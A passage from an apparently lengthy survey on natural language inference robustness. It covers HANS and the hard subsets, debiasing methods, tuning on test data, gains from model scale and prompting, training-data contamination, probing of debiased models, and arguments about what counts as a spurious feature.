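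Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues first kept γ at 2 and scored 69.3% on HANS. They note that Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) had chosen their settings on the test set. For a fair comparison, they did the same, trying five values of γ on HANS. The best was 3, which scored 72.0% on HANS but lowered MultiNLI accuracy from 84.0% to 82.8%. Tuning on HANS added 2.7 points, more than half of PoE's gain over ordinary training.

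Tuning the strength of debiasing on HANS is especially misleading because the strength partly acts as a threshold for predicting entailment. Exactly half of HANS's pairs are labeled entailment, so tuning will tend to find a strength that suits that balance but may not suit other data.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, acknowledge the problem and limit the number of new settings. They report that their method's HANS accuracy had a variance of 0.99 as they changed its main setting, compared with 1.10 to 8.80 for earlier methods. But their HANS results peak near 0.2, the value they used for that setting.

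It would be fairer to fix a method's settings in advance, or to choose them on some of HANS's subcases and report results on the others. A random split of HANS wouldn't be enough, since both halves would contain pairs from the same templates.

### Methods since 2023

Jeon and colleagues suspected that an ordinary three-label classifier makes a poor bias detector. Its probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one label's probability means raising another's, and the classifier can become confident for no good reason. They instead trained three small classifiers, each of which predicts only whether a pair has one particular label, and used them together in a product of experts (PoE).

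With this method, BERT averaged 72.6% on HANS over five runs, with 93.5% on entailed pairs and 51.8% on non-entailed pairs. That gives a d′ of 1.56, slightly above the 1.46 of Sanh and colleagues' ordinary BERT but below the 1.86 from their more detailed results. The method raised HANS accuracy by ten points but did not clearly change how well BERT distinguished entailed from non-entailed pairs.

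Korakakis and colleagues changed the model's internal representations instead of the loss. Their method first uses TinyBERT to find the training pairs that go against the biases, namely those it gets wrong. During training, whenever BERT processes one of the other pairs, the method mixes in the representation of a randomly chosen difficult pair with the same label:

mixed representation = (1 − λ) × (easy pair) + λ × (difficult pair)

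The share λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the easy pair always has the larger share. This should weaken the link between the bias and the label without discarding easy pairs.

The next table compares recent results for BERT, in per cent. The second row for *UNMASK* is for a version that gives extra weight to rare combinations of cue and label.

| Source | Method | HANS, ordinary | HANS, debiased | MultiNLI, ordinary | MultiNLI, debiased |
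|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | One bias model per label | 62.4 | 72.6 | 84.5 | 82.7 |
| Korakakis and colleagues | Mixed representations | 62.4 | 75.6 | 84.9 | 84.6 |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | PoE, automatically found cues | 52.4 | 63.8 | 84.6 | 83.7 |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | The same with extra weighting | 52.4 | 65.0 | 84.6 | – |

Mixed representations gave the highest HANS score, 75.6%, and barely lowered accuracy on MultiNLI. However, the paper gives no results by label, and the score falls within the 69% to 77% range that ordinary BERT might reach with a different threshold, depending on the widths of the two curves. Better evidence comes from the edited MultiNLI pairs of Naik and colleagues, on which mixed representations scored 66.5%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. Nine earlier debiasing methods scored between 61.9% and 63.1% on these pairs, even though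 all nine had gained at least seven points on HANS.

Ravuru and Srivastava automated the search for biases. They used GPT-4o to write short pieces of code that detect surface patterns, such as whether more than half of the words overlap. They then used statistical tests to select ten patterns that predicted a label in MultiNLI. To check whether a trained model used a pattern, they had GPT-4o remove the pattern from a sentence pair without changing the correct label, and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six.

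Their best method raised BERT's score on HANS by 12.6 points, but from an unusually low baseline. The debiased model scored 65.0%, less than three points above the ordinary BERT in the other two papers. Results also varied widely between runs. The three PoE runs got 51%, 75% and 37% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right.

In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) found that product-of-experts training lowered a model's agreement with a hypothesis-only classifier from 49.9% to 45%, while SNLI accuracy fell only slightly, from 89.3% to 89.1%. The model still had trouble with negation and numbers.

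*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers a theory of why removing one bias can make a model do worse on some pairs. In a simplified linear model, each cue adds to or subtracts from the evidence for the correct label. In an invented example, the meaning of a pair counts for 2, overlap for 3 and a hypothesis cue for 2. If overlap misleads but the hypothesis cue helps, the total is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, and the answer is right. Debiasing against the hypothesis cue leaves 2 − 3 = −1, making the answer wrong. In the worst case, where both cues mislead, the same debiasing raises the total from −3 to −1.

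This could lower a model's HANS score after debiasing against hypothesis artifacts, though the drop in the cross-test was small enough to be due to chance. Alavi's theory is about a different kind of debiasing, which trains a model on inputs edited to alter a suspected cue without changing the label. In simulations of the linear model, 98.4% of the losses that the theory predicted occurred. When Alavi edited only half of the training inputs, so that the model still relied somewhat on the altered cues, just 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

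## Gains from larger models and from prompting

On HANS, debiasing mostly made BERT answer "entailment" less often. Larger models and better pretraining have brought bigger gains, and have also made models better at distinguishing entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. Prompted language models often do better still, but HANS tests something different in a model not fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

### Size and pretraining in fine-tuned models

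The main results on model size are now dated. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned ten models on MultiNLI, once with a widely used software library and once with their own code. The table gives accuracy in per cent for eight of them. The MultiNLI column shows results from the library runs.

| Model | Weights (millions) | MultiNLI | HANS, library | HANS, own code |
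|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-medium | 42 | 79.6 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 83.1 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | 85.1 | 70.6 | 70.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.3 | 80.0 | 82.1 |

MultiNLI accuracy rises by 15 points from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, but HANS accuracy stays at chance. Only the larger BERT models improve on HANS. Model size doesn't fully explain HANS accuracy, since RoBERTa-base scores 19 points higher on HANS than BERT-base with the library code, though the two are about the same size and differ mainly in pretraining. ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer, so it does far more computation than its small number of weights suggests.

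Bhargava and colleagues report only the average accuracy over the two labels. Ravuru and Srivastava found that RoBERTa outperformed BERT only on the non-entailed pairs (50.5% against 5.4%). RoBERTa's d′ was 2.18, compared with 0.90 for BERT, a much clearer improvement than any debiasing method achieved.

Pretraining also raised scores on SNLI's hard subset, from 69% for InferSent to 83% for RoBERTa. It therefore helped on both HANS and the hard subset, unlike most debiasing methods that target a single bias.

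The two HANS columns show that HANS scores are hard to compare across papers. A change of code raised BERT-base's HANS score by 15 points, with no change in architecture and almost none in MultiNLI accuracy. Published HANS scores for ordinary BERT-base ranged from 50.0% to 62.5% at the time.

#### Learning from the rare counterexamples

Training length is part of the explanation. Bhargava and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning raised HANS accuracy and barely changed MultiNLI accuracy in the larger models. They cite Tu and colleagues (2020), who attribute this to a few MultiNLI pairs that resemble those in HANS and take a model longer to learn. Without these pairs in the training data, longer fine-tuning did not help.

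McCoy and colleagues counted 261 training pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic. Over three passes through the data, these pairs account for 783 of nearly 1.2 million examples. A model that doesn't already represent the relevant grammar could only memorise so few pairs, but a well-pretrained model that does may learn something general from them, which fits the missed connection hypothesis.

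Another experiment by Bhargava and colleagues suggests that the mix of training pairs also matters. They trained RoBERTa-large on some easy pairs and then on increasing numbers of pairs that were hard for it. With about a quarter of the training data, the model did well on both MultiNLI and HANS. Adding another 13% of the data removed the gain on HANS. They found no comparable mix for BERT-base.

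Even a model that does fairly well on HANS may default to predicting entailment when its confidence is low. Bhargava and colleagues took training pairs on which BERT and RoBERTa had low confidence and corrupted the spelling of 30% of the content words. Accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points on entailed pairs and fell by 8 to 29 points on contradictions, even though the corruption reduced exact matches between the sentences and so should have made a model relying on overlap predict entailment less often. One of their explanations is that the corruption hid the subtler evidence for non-entailment but left enough overlap for the models to predict entailment.

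### What prompting changes

Prompting gives a model the task as text, without changing its weights. The text might be a premise followed by the question of whether the hypothesis is true. The prompt may also contain a few solved examples, often called "shots".

McCoy and colleagues designed HANS to test whether a model trained on data like MultiNLI had learned to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. A prompted model has not gone through that training, so a low score on non-entailed pairs may have other causes. The model may tend to answer "yes" whatever the question, apply a looser standard of entailment, or match the balance of labels in the prompt's examples. A high score is also less informative than it would be for a fine-tuned model, because it doesn't show that the model avoided learning the shortcut from biased training data.

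In an early test, adding examples to the prompt greatly improved accuracy on HANS. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) tested a language model from Microsoft and NVIDIA with 530 billion weights in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*. It scored 51.6% with no examples, 60.0% with one and 73.2% with several. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, never did much better than chance.

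Much of the gain from examples had little to do with grammar. Without examples, Megatron-Turing put only 70% of its probability on the two permitted answers, "True" and "False", and it gave one of them much more than the other. Two examples raised the total to 100% and made the split more even.

The model also answered "non-entailment" more often when more of the examples in the prompt were non-entailed. Accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73% even when both examples in a two-example prompt were entailed pairs. With more examples and an adjusted decision threshold, Smith and colleagues reached 78.6%. As with debiasing, a higher HANS score can come from adjusting the threshold.

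In these tests, the prompt examples came from HANS but never from the same subcase as the pair the model had to label. When Smith and colleagues allowed examples from the same subcase, accuracy rose substantially as they added more. The model was therefore learning about particular constructions from the prompt. Smith and colleagues conclude that prompting does not automatically solve the problem of narrow training data.

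### Ten prompted models, by label and heuristic

*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models on 600 HANS pairs, 100 for each combination of heuristic and label. The prompts contained eight MultiNLI examples and asked whether the hypothesis was "definitely true". In a second version, the examples also included hand-written reasoning about the grammar of the two sentences, and the model had to produce such reasoning before answering. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

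| Model | Entailed | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: all | With reasoning: entailed | With reasoning: non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56 | 86 | 76 | 85 | 82 | 99 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92 | 99 | 70 | 74 | 81 | 97 | 59 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72 | 98 | 86 | 88 | 91 | 97 | 57 |
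| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 97 | 99 | 50 | 61 | 70 | 100 | 48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 | 82 | 27 | 9 | 39 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 94 | 48 | 49 | 64 | 97 | 58 |
| PaLM | 98 | 97 | 57 | 27 | 60 | 99 | 55 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 78 | 36 | 3 | 39 | 100 | 46 |
| Llama 2 | 94 | 99 | 78 | 27 | 68 | 98 | 51 |
| CodeLlama | 89 | 96 | 56 | 55 | 69 | 68 | 79 |

The lexical overlap heuristic has largely disappeared. All ten models that answered directly got at least 78% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, while the best of 100 fine-tuned BERT runs got 55%. Nine of the ten also got at least 80% of the entailed overlap pairs right, so most weren't just labeling every pair as non-entailed.

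The models did much worse on non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs. Some of these errors may reflect a loose standard of entailment more than a failure to parse the sentence. Many people told that "the tourists said that the lawyer danced" would assume that the lawyer did dance, and the annotators who labeled the MultiNLI examples in the prompt accepted such inferences. A loose standard doesn't explain errors on a pair like "The managers near the scientist shouted" and "The scientist shouted", where the grammar of the first sentence gives no reason to believe the second.

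Flan-PaLM is PaLM further trained on a large collection of tasks written as instructions. It got 39% of the non-entailed pairs right, compared with PaLM's 60%, and only 3% of those in the constituent category. The collection includes MultiNLI and other standard NLI datasets, which may be one reason for the drop. So even a prompted model may have been trained on the data whose biases HANS targets.

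#### Reasoning before the answer

Overall accuracy fell in nine of the ten models when they had to reason first. Most of the models got more entailed pairs right but fewer non-entailed pairs, so Mueller and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the models rely more on the heuristics.

The measure d′, which shows how well a model tells the two kinds of pair apart, barely changed for GPT-4 (2.24 to 2.08), PaLM (2.31 to 2.45) and Llama 2 (2.02 to 2.08). With 300 pairs per label, these differences could easily be chance. The three models became somewhat more likely to answer "yes" without clearly getting worse at telling the pairs apart. GPT-3 did get worse, with its d′ falling from 1.07 to 0.27. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 8% and 9% are lower than guessing between two answers would give, so it may often have failed to give a usable answer.

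The type of reasoning probably contributed, because the prompts required a list of subjects, verbs and objects, which need not lead to a judgement about meaning. In the paper's sample output, the model names the wrong subject for the hypothesis "The lawyer advised the actor" and then wrongly answers "Yes". These results provide little evidence about recent models trained to reason at length.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

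The most recent HANS scores for prompted models come from two 2025 papers. Min and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 82% both with no examples in the prompt and with five. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, tested GPT-4o and four other models with eight SNLI examples in the prompt. In their own method, the model explains why each of the three labels might be correct, then picks the label with the best explanation.

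They also used PI-SP, the 371-pair MultiNLI hard set from *HypoNLI*. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over four choices of examples.

| Model | HANS, ordinary prompt | HANS, explanations | PI-SP, ordinary prompt | PI-SP, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 88.9 | 77.9 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9 | 88.4 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1 | 85.4 | 72.9 | 83.7 |
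| Phi-4 (14 billion weights) | 81.0 | 84.5 | 71.6 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8 billion weights) | 74.7 | 81.7 | 62.7 | 68.7 |

On HANS, the ceiling should be close to 100%, since grammar determines the labels. The best score here is about eight points below the linguists' average of 97% and well above the crowd workers' 76%. Prompts still matter a lot for some models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73% without writing explanations and 12 points higher with them, so 73% was not the limit of what it could parse. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across the four choices of examples and test pairs. Sampling 500 test pairs each time would by itself produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points.

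Honda and Oka report only overall accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the remaining errors still follow the heuristics. Min and colleagues offer a hint for GPT-4o. When they added the graphs of who did what to whom, accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, and GPT-4o answered "non-entailment" 1,759 more times. If these figures cover all 30,000 pairs, roughly 1,600 of those extra answers were correct. GPT-4o had apparently been accepting too many hypotheses when given only the sentences.

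Min and colleagues attribute the gain to the graphs exaggerating small differences in wording, not to a better grasp of meaning. The same graphs also led to more rejections on MultiNLI, but lowered accuracy there from 91% to 75%.

The PI-SP scores are less impressive. GPT-4o scored 77.9% with an ordinary prompt, and a BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI scored 75.0%. The set is too small for this difference to show clearly that GPT-4o is better, though BERT had the advantage of learning how MultiNLI's annotators use the labels. Nobody has measured how many of PI-SP's labels are wrong, so the best achievable score is unknown.

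The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025. Nobody seems to have published HANS scores for the leading models of late 2026, which may well be closer to the ceiling. There also seem to be no published scores for these newer models on the original SNLI and MultiNLI hard subsets, although *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (2023) included SNLI's hard subset in its tests of prompted models.

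A stronger model would not necessarily score high on MultiNLI's hard subsets. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports the accuracy of eight language models on ordinary MultiNLI. The reasoning model Grok 4.7 scored 71.8% on 400 pairs and GPT-4o 81.5%, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base scored 87.8%. But Grok 4.7 had the study's best score on ANLI (77.9%), a dataset from *Adversarial NLI* (2019) whose hypotheses people wrote to fool strong models. Its low MultiNLI score may therefore come from disagreement with the annotators about borderline pairs. Such disagreement would lower scores even more on the hard subsets, where wrong and disputed labels are probably more common.

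### Small language models fine-tuned on MultiNLI

The original HANS pattern still appears when researchers fine-tune newer models. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on a small part of MultiNLI.

| Model | MultiNLI matched | HANS overall | Entailed | Non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
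| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0 | 69.6 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.8 | 72.2 | 99.2 | 45.1 |

Both models are more than twenty times the size of RoBERTa-large and more accurate on MultiNLI, but they score about eight to ten points lower on HANS than it did in the standard runs of Bhargava and colleagues. The small training set may be the reason. A random part of MultiNLI contains only a proportional share of the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic, so the training data contained very little evidence against it. A training method that also used written descriptions of the right and wrong rules raised the scores on non-entailed examples only to 47.5% and 50.3%.

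The choice of training data can also help. In *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, Popovič and Färber (2025) fine-tuned the larger DeBERTa on ANLI, and it scored 79.1% on HANS. Another version, which labels the individual words of the premise and derives its answer from them, was only about two points less accurate on ANLI but scored 33.0% on HANS.

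Popovič and Färber take the 33.0% as a sign of shallow heuristics, but a model that followed the three HANS heuristics exactly would score 50%, because it would get the entailed half of the pairs right and the other half wrong. A model can score 33% only if it accepts non-entailed hypotheses more often than entailed ones, or if there is a problem in how its answers are mapped onto HANS's two labels.

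### Test data in the training data

HANS, its labels, and the program that generates it have been public since 2019. Of the hard subsets, only MultiNLI's test-hard sets still have hidden labels.

A model could do well on HANS without memorising the test pairs, since training on new pairs from the same templates was enough to bring BERT to 100% on the non-entailed test pairs. Developers often filter their training data to remove passages that share long strings of words with a test set, as Smith and colleagues did for Megatron-Turing's test tasks. Such a filter would not catch new pairs made with HANS's public generator.

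Collections of NLI datasets for fine-tuning pose the same problem if they include HANS or similar templated data. A HANS score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developers list the datasets they used. Mueller and colleagues mention that Google's chatbot Bard said it had seen HANS, but a chatbot's statements about its own training are weak evidence.

GPT-4o's published scores of 82% to 88% are some evidence that it has not learned HANS's templates from labelled examples. A model that had learned them should score close to 100%, as BERT did. A future score of 99% would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect either learned templates or better inference.

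#### Familiar cues without memorised pairs

For MultiNLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to separate memorised test pairs from cues like those in the hard-subset literature. They removed every noun from the sentences and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

share retained = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (ordinary accuracy − chance)

The fine-tuned RoBERTa-base kept 72% of its advantage on MultiNLI, so it still got about 73% of the pairs right. The language models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of theirs on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI.

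If the models were recognising pairs from their training data, they should lose less accuracy on pairs whose text occurs there. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched OLMo 2's public pretraining data for 13-word strings from the test sets. They found matches for 21% of the premises in MultiNLI and about 72% of those in the first two parts of ANLI. They then compared four open models' results on pairs with and without a match. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

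This search leaves out hypotheses shorter than 13 words, and many are that short. Another experiment in the paper avoids the problem by using 368 new pairs, most with premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MultiNLI's style and some under instructions that ruled out known cues such as negation in contradictions. With nouns removed, all eight tested models kept more of their advantage on the pairs in MultiNLI's style than on the pairs written to avoid known cues, though none of them could have seen the pairs before.

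Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also used a hypothesis-only classifier to split MultiNLI into easy and hard pairs. When they removed nouns, the three language models that lost the least accuracy overall lost less on the easy pairs than on the hard ones. Removing function words instead, which include cues such as "no", reduced these models' accuracy more on the easy pairs. So prompted models can use hypothesis cues without fine-tuning on MultiNLI. However, these tests don't show how much the models rely on cues in intact sentences, because a cue is often the best evidence left once the nouns are gone.

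### Answers from memory

Language models also have biases that HANS and the hard subsets were not built to detect. McKenna and colleagues (2023) describe a tendency to affirm a hypothesis that the model learned as true in training, regardless of the premise. For example, a model might judge that a premise about the weather in Paris entails "Paris is the capital of France."

HANS cannot reveal this bias because its hypotheses are about unnamed people. Memorized facts cannot determine whether "the artist mentioned the senators". Most SNLI captions also describe unnamed people. MultiNLI has more hypotheses about real places and events, but a hypothesis-only classifier trained on its labels selects the hard pairs by their wording rather than by whether the hypothesis is a known fact.

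Honda and Oka found related errors on ANLI, whose premises often describe real people and works. They examined 100 pairs for which GPT-4o wrote explanations. In seven, the version that explained all three labels was wrong but a version with a single explanation was right, and in three of those it had used outside knowledge. In one case, it relied on background knowledge about a film director instead of what the premise said.

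## Whether a gain shows inference ability

Papers often move from a higher score on HANS or a hard subset to the conclusion that a model has become better at inference. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A model that relies on the bias fails the test.
2. So a model that passes the test does not rely on the bias.
3. A model that does not rely on the bias uses the meaning of the sentences.
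4. What a model does on the test, it also does elsewhere.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give a general form for such arguments. With M for the measured scores, A for additional assumptions and I for the conclusion, it is

M and A → I

If the test pairs are a large random sample and nobody used them to build the model, its accuracy on new pairs from the same source should be close to its test accuracy. For HANS, the source is a program that fills in templates for thirty kinds of sentence pair. Any wider conclusion requires more assumptions, such as the four premises.

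The term "inference ability" can lead readers to assume that a model that improves on one kind of inference can also do others. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) warns that people understand a term like "reasoning" as they would for another person, and so expect related abilities to come with it. A person who can work out who visited whom in a HANS sentence will also see that "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", but a model that gets the first right may well get the second wrong.

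### Passing a test while still using the bias

The first premise is true by construction for a model that always follows a heuristic. McCoy and colleagues chose their examples so that such a model is "guaranteed to fail" on particular parts of HANS. But a model that treats overlap or a hypothesis cue as one piece of evidence among several may pass. In the earlier invented example, a model that read premises correctly 90% of the time scored 90% on the hard pairs, although it had kept everything it had learned about the cue. A pass therefore shows only that the model doesn't rely on the bias alone, and the second premise requires more than that.

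A score can also rise after training that doesn't target the bias being tested. Ravuru and Srivastava used product of experts (PoE) to train BERT against cues found with pointwise mutual information. Each cue was a single word in one of the two sentences, so none could capture word overlap. BERT still got 40% of the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS right, compared with 10% after ordinary training. The 40% comes from a single training run, and ordinary BERT runs have scored from 5% to 55% on these pairs, so the gain may be partly luck. If the gain is real, it seems more likely to come from BERT predicting "entailment" less often in general than from a change in how it treats overlap.

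#### Using the bias backwards

A model can even pass by using the bias in reverse. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. In the VQA-CP dataset they examined, the usual answer to a type of question differs between training and test data. If "yes" is the most common answer to questions that begin "Is there a" in the training data, "no" tends to be the most common in the test data.

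They wrote a program that ignores the image. It counts how often each answer goes with each question type in the training data, then picks test answers at random with probabilities inversely proportional to those counts. If 80% of the training answers for a question type are "yes" and 20% are "no", the weights are 1/80 and 1/20, so the program answers "no" 80% of the time.

This program got 83% of the yes/no test questions right, while the best published method listed in the paper got 73%. On held-out questions with the same distribution as the training data, the program got only 55%. A trained model showed the same pattern when it was barred from giving its top answer. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 82% on the yes/no test questions and fell from 79% to 44% on the held-out ones.

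Teney and colleagues argue that many published methods benefited from the same trick, on purpose or by accident. Most depended on knowing how the test differed from the training data, and most researchers also chose their settings on the test set. The usual check on ordinary data did not expose the problem because researchers first retrained the model on a more balanced dataset. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both ordinary data and data that differs from the training set.

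HANS partly protects against this trick because half of its pairs are entailed, so a model that always answered against the overlap heuristic would score only 50% overall. That protection is lost when researchers look mainly at the non-entailed half, which Gao and colleagues call "the key robustness metric for shallow heuristic reliance". The hard subsets have no such balance, so a model that had learned to avoid the hypothesis-only classifier's answer would improve on them, and researchers could detect this only from its score on the easy subset.

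Researchers also design debiasing methods for NLI with a known test in mind. When they give a bias-only model the feature "the premise contains all the hypothesis's words", they build the definition of the lexical overlap heuristic that HANS tests into the training. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a method can counter a bias they have already identified, but it is poor evidence that the method would help against one they haven't.

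#### Probing debiased models

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) looked inside the models to see what debiasing had changed. For *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, they used a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a property of the input from a model's internal representation. The procedure for overlap was as follows:

1. Fine-tune BERT on MultiNLI, with or without debiasing, and then leave its weights alone.
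2. Record the list of numbers that BERT computes for each sentence pair just before its output layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell from these numbers whether the premise contains all the hypothesis's words. Half of the pairs have this property.
4. Calculate how many bits it takes to transmit the yes/no answers with the help of the probe's predictions. The probe trains only on answers already sent, so a property that is harder to learn costs more bits.

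Without a probe, each answer takes one bit to encode. Compression is the number of bits without the probe divided by the number with it. A compression of 3.2 means about 0.31 bits per answer, and higher values mean the probe can extract the property more easily. The table shows some of the results, averaged over five runs, next to each model's accuracy on the matching non-entailed part of HANS.

| BERT model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS accuracy | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS accuracy |
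|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 39% | 3.2 | 7% |
| PoE, overlap features | 4.0 | 65% | 4.2 | 17% |
| Focal loss, overlap features | 4.0 | 67% | 4.4 | 28% |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.9 | 74% | 4.7 | 58% |

Mendelson and Belinkov found that information about overlap was easier to extract from every debiased model trained on MultiNLI than from the model trained without debiasing. Increasing γ, the strength of focal loss, from 1 to 4 made it easier still.

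They also compared gains on the tests with gains in compression across methods, for three biases and three datasets, one of them a fact-checking dataset. Six of the seven correlations were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was −0.26 for the negation bias on MultiNLI, where some debiased models had higher compression without scoring better on the hard subset. Each correlation was computed from only six to eight models, and none would be significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence that debiased models have higher compression is stronger than the evidence that compression rises with robustness.

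These results refute the second premise if it means that a model that passes no longer encodes the bias. They don't show that the model's answers still depend on the bias in a harmful way, because a probe measures what can be extracted from a representation, whether or not the model uses it. Mendelson and Belinkov say that more extractable bias "is not necessarily a bad trait".

### Which features a model should ignore

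It matters that a model still represents overlap only if a good model would ignore overlap. Researchers disagree about whether it would, because they define "spurious" differently.

The strictest position comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a language-understanding task no simple feature, such as a single word, should carry any information about the label by itself. With three labels, this means

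p(label | word) = 1/3 for every word and every label

Their main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually appears in praise, but a competent speaker knows that negation or sarcasm can reverse it and would not judge a review by that word alone. A model that benefits from the correlation has learned how often people use words in certain ways, which they distinguish from learning how words combine to form meanings.

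They also show why data written by people will break this rule. Suppose there are two labels and a feature that is equally common with both. The person collecting the data rejects a share *r* of the examples in which the feature goes with label 0. Among the examples that remain with the feature, the share with label 1 is

1 / (2 − *r*)

If *r* is 20%, the share is 56% instead of 50%. Collecting more data in the same way does not change this share and only makes its deviation from 50% easier to detect.

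Their statistical test for artifacts takes this into account. At the strict threshold they used for SNLI, a word that occurs 100 times must have the same label about 57% of the time to count as an artifact, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%. The test therefore flags many common words that pointwise mutual information ranks low, including "for" and "to" for neutral and "there" and "near" for entailment. Models learn these associations. When the input was a single word, a model trained on SNLI gave "entailment" a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for words strongly flagged for entailment than for weakly correlated ones.

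Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a feature can predict a label for different reasons. Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so 75% of the sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" then predicts the label, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "The pizza was delicious" does not change the sentiment. This kind of correlation worries people because it would fail among reviewers with other tastes.

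Conversely, a word can affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose that half of the positive sentences have the form "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", and that half of the negative ones have the form "was disappointing" and half "wasn't delicious". Neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the label by itself, but changing either one flips it. In Eisenstein's small grammar, several probabilities must balance exactly for every word to be uninformative, and they will almost never do so in real language. He concludes that telling harmful correlations from harmless ones requires knowledge of the task.

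Joshi, Pan and He (2022) turn a similar distinction into two measures in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature, for an example that has both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, for an example that has neither.

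Under one definition, a feature is spurious if it is not sufficient on its own to determine the label. Some spurious features are irrelevant, like a director's name in a film review, and a model should ignore them. Others are necessary, like the word "not" in the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". The premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts this hypothesis, but one can't tell what the label should be without seeing "not".

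They class word overlap among the necessary features. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" or "paid" with "liked" in just one of the sentences removes the entailment. Only a synonym would preserve it, and a random replacement is seldom a synonym. A model should therefore consider which words the sentences share, but its mistake on HANS is to consider nothing else.

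This explains the probing results well. To reject "The lawyer visited the doctors", a model has to represent both that all the words match and that their roles do not, so training it to get such pairs right may make the match easier to extract from its representations. Joshi and colleagues tested this explanation with an irrelevant feature. They added two exclamation marks to some MultiNLI hypotheses, 90% of which were neutral. Balancing the labels within each group of training pairs reduced the probe's compression for the exclamation marks from 47.6 to 10.2, but left it almost unchanged for overlap, at 3.5 and 3.6. The contrast is less clear for the other methods, because PoE lowered the figure for the exclamation marks only to 42.9 and focal loss did not lower it at all.

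They then tried to delete each feature from the representation of a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Deleting the exclamation-mark feature lowered accuracy only slightly. Deleting the overlap feature caused a large drop in accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap, even though one might have expected the deletion to help on those pairs.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, add that some correlations are worth keeping. Writers leave a lot unstated, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. A model without these assumptions would be worse at understanding language, even though every one of them is sometimes wrong.

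Gardner and colleagues' position is reasonable as a standard for tests, since a test on which single words predict the label can't show that a model combines them, but it is too strict as a standard for models. The premise about passing is easier to defend if it means only that a model that passes does not predict the label from the bias alone, and the probing results don't conflict with that claim.

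### A program that knows thirty templates

The step from avoiding a bias to using meaning is the weakest in the argument. Imagine a program that can handle the thirty HANS subcases and nothing else:

1. It replaces every noun, verb and preposition from the HANS word lists with the name of its category, and keeps track of repeated words.
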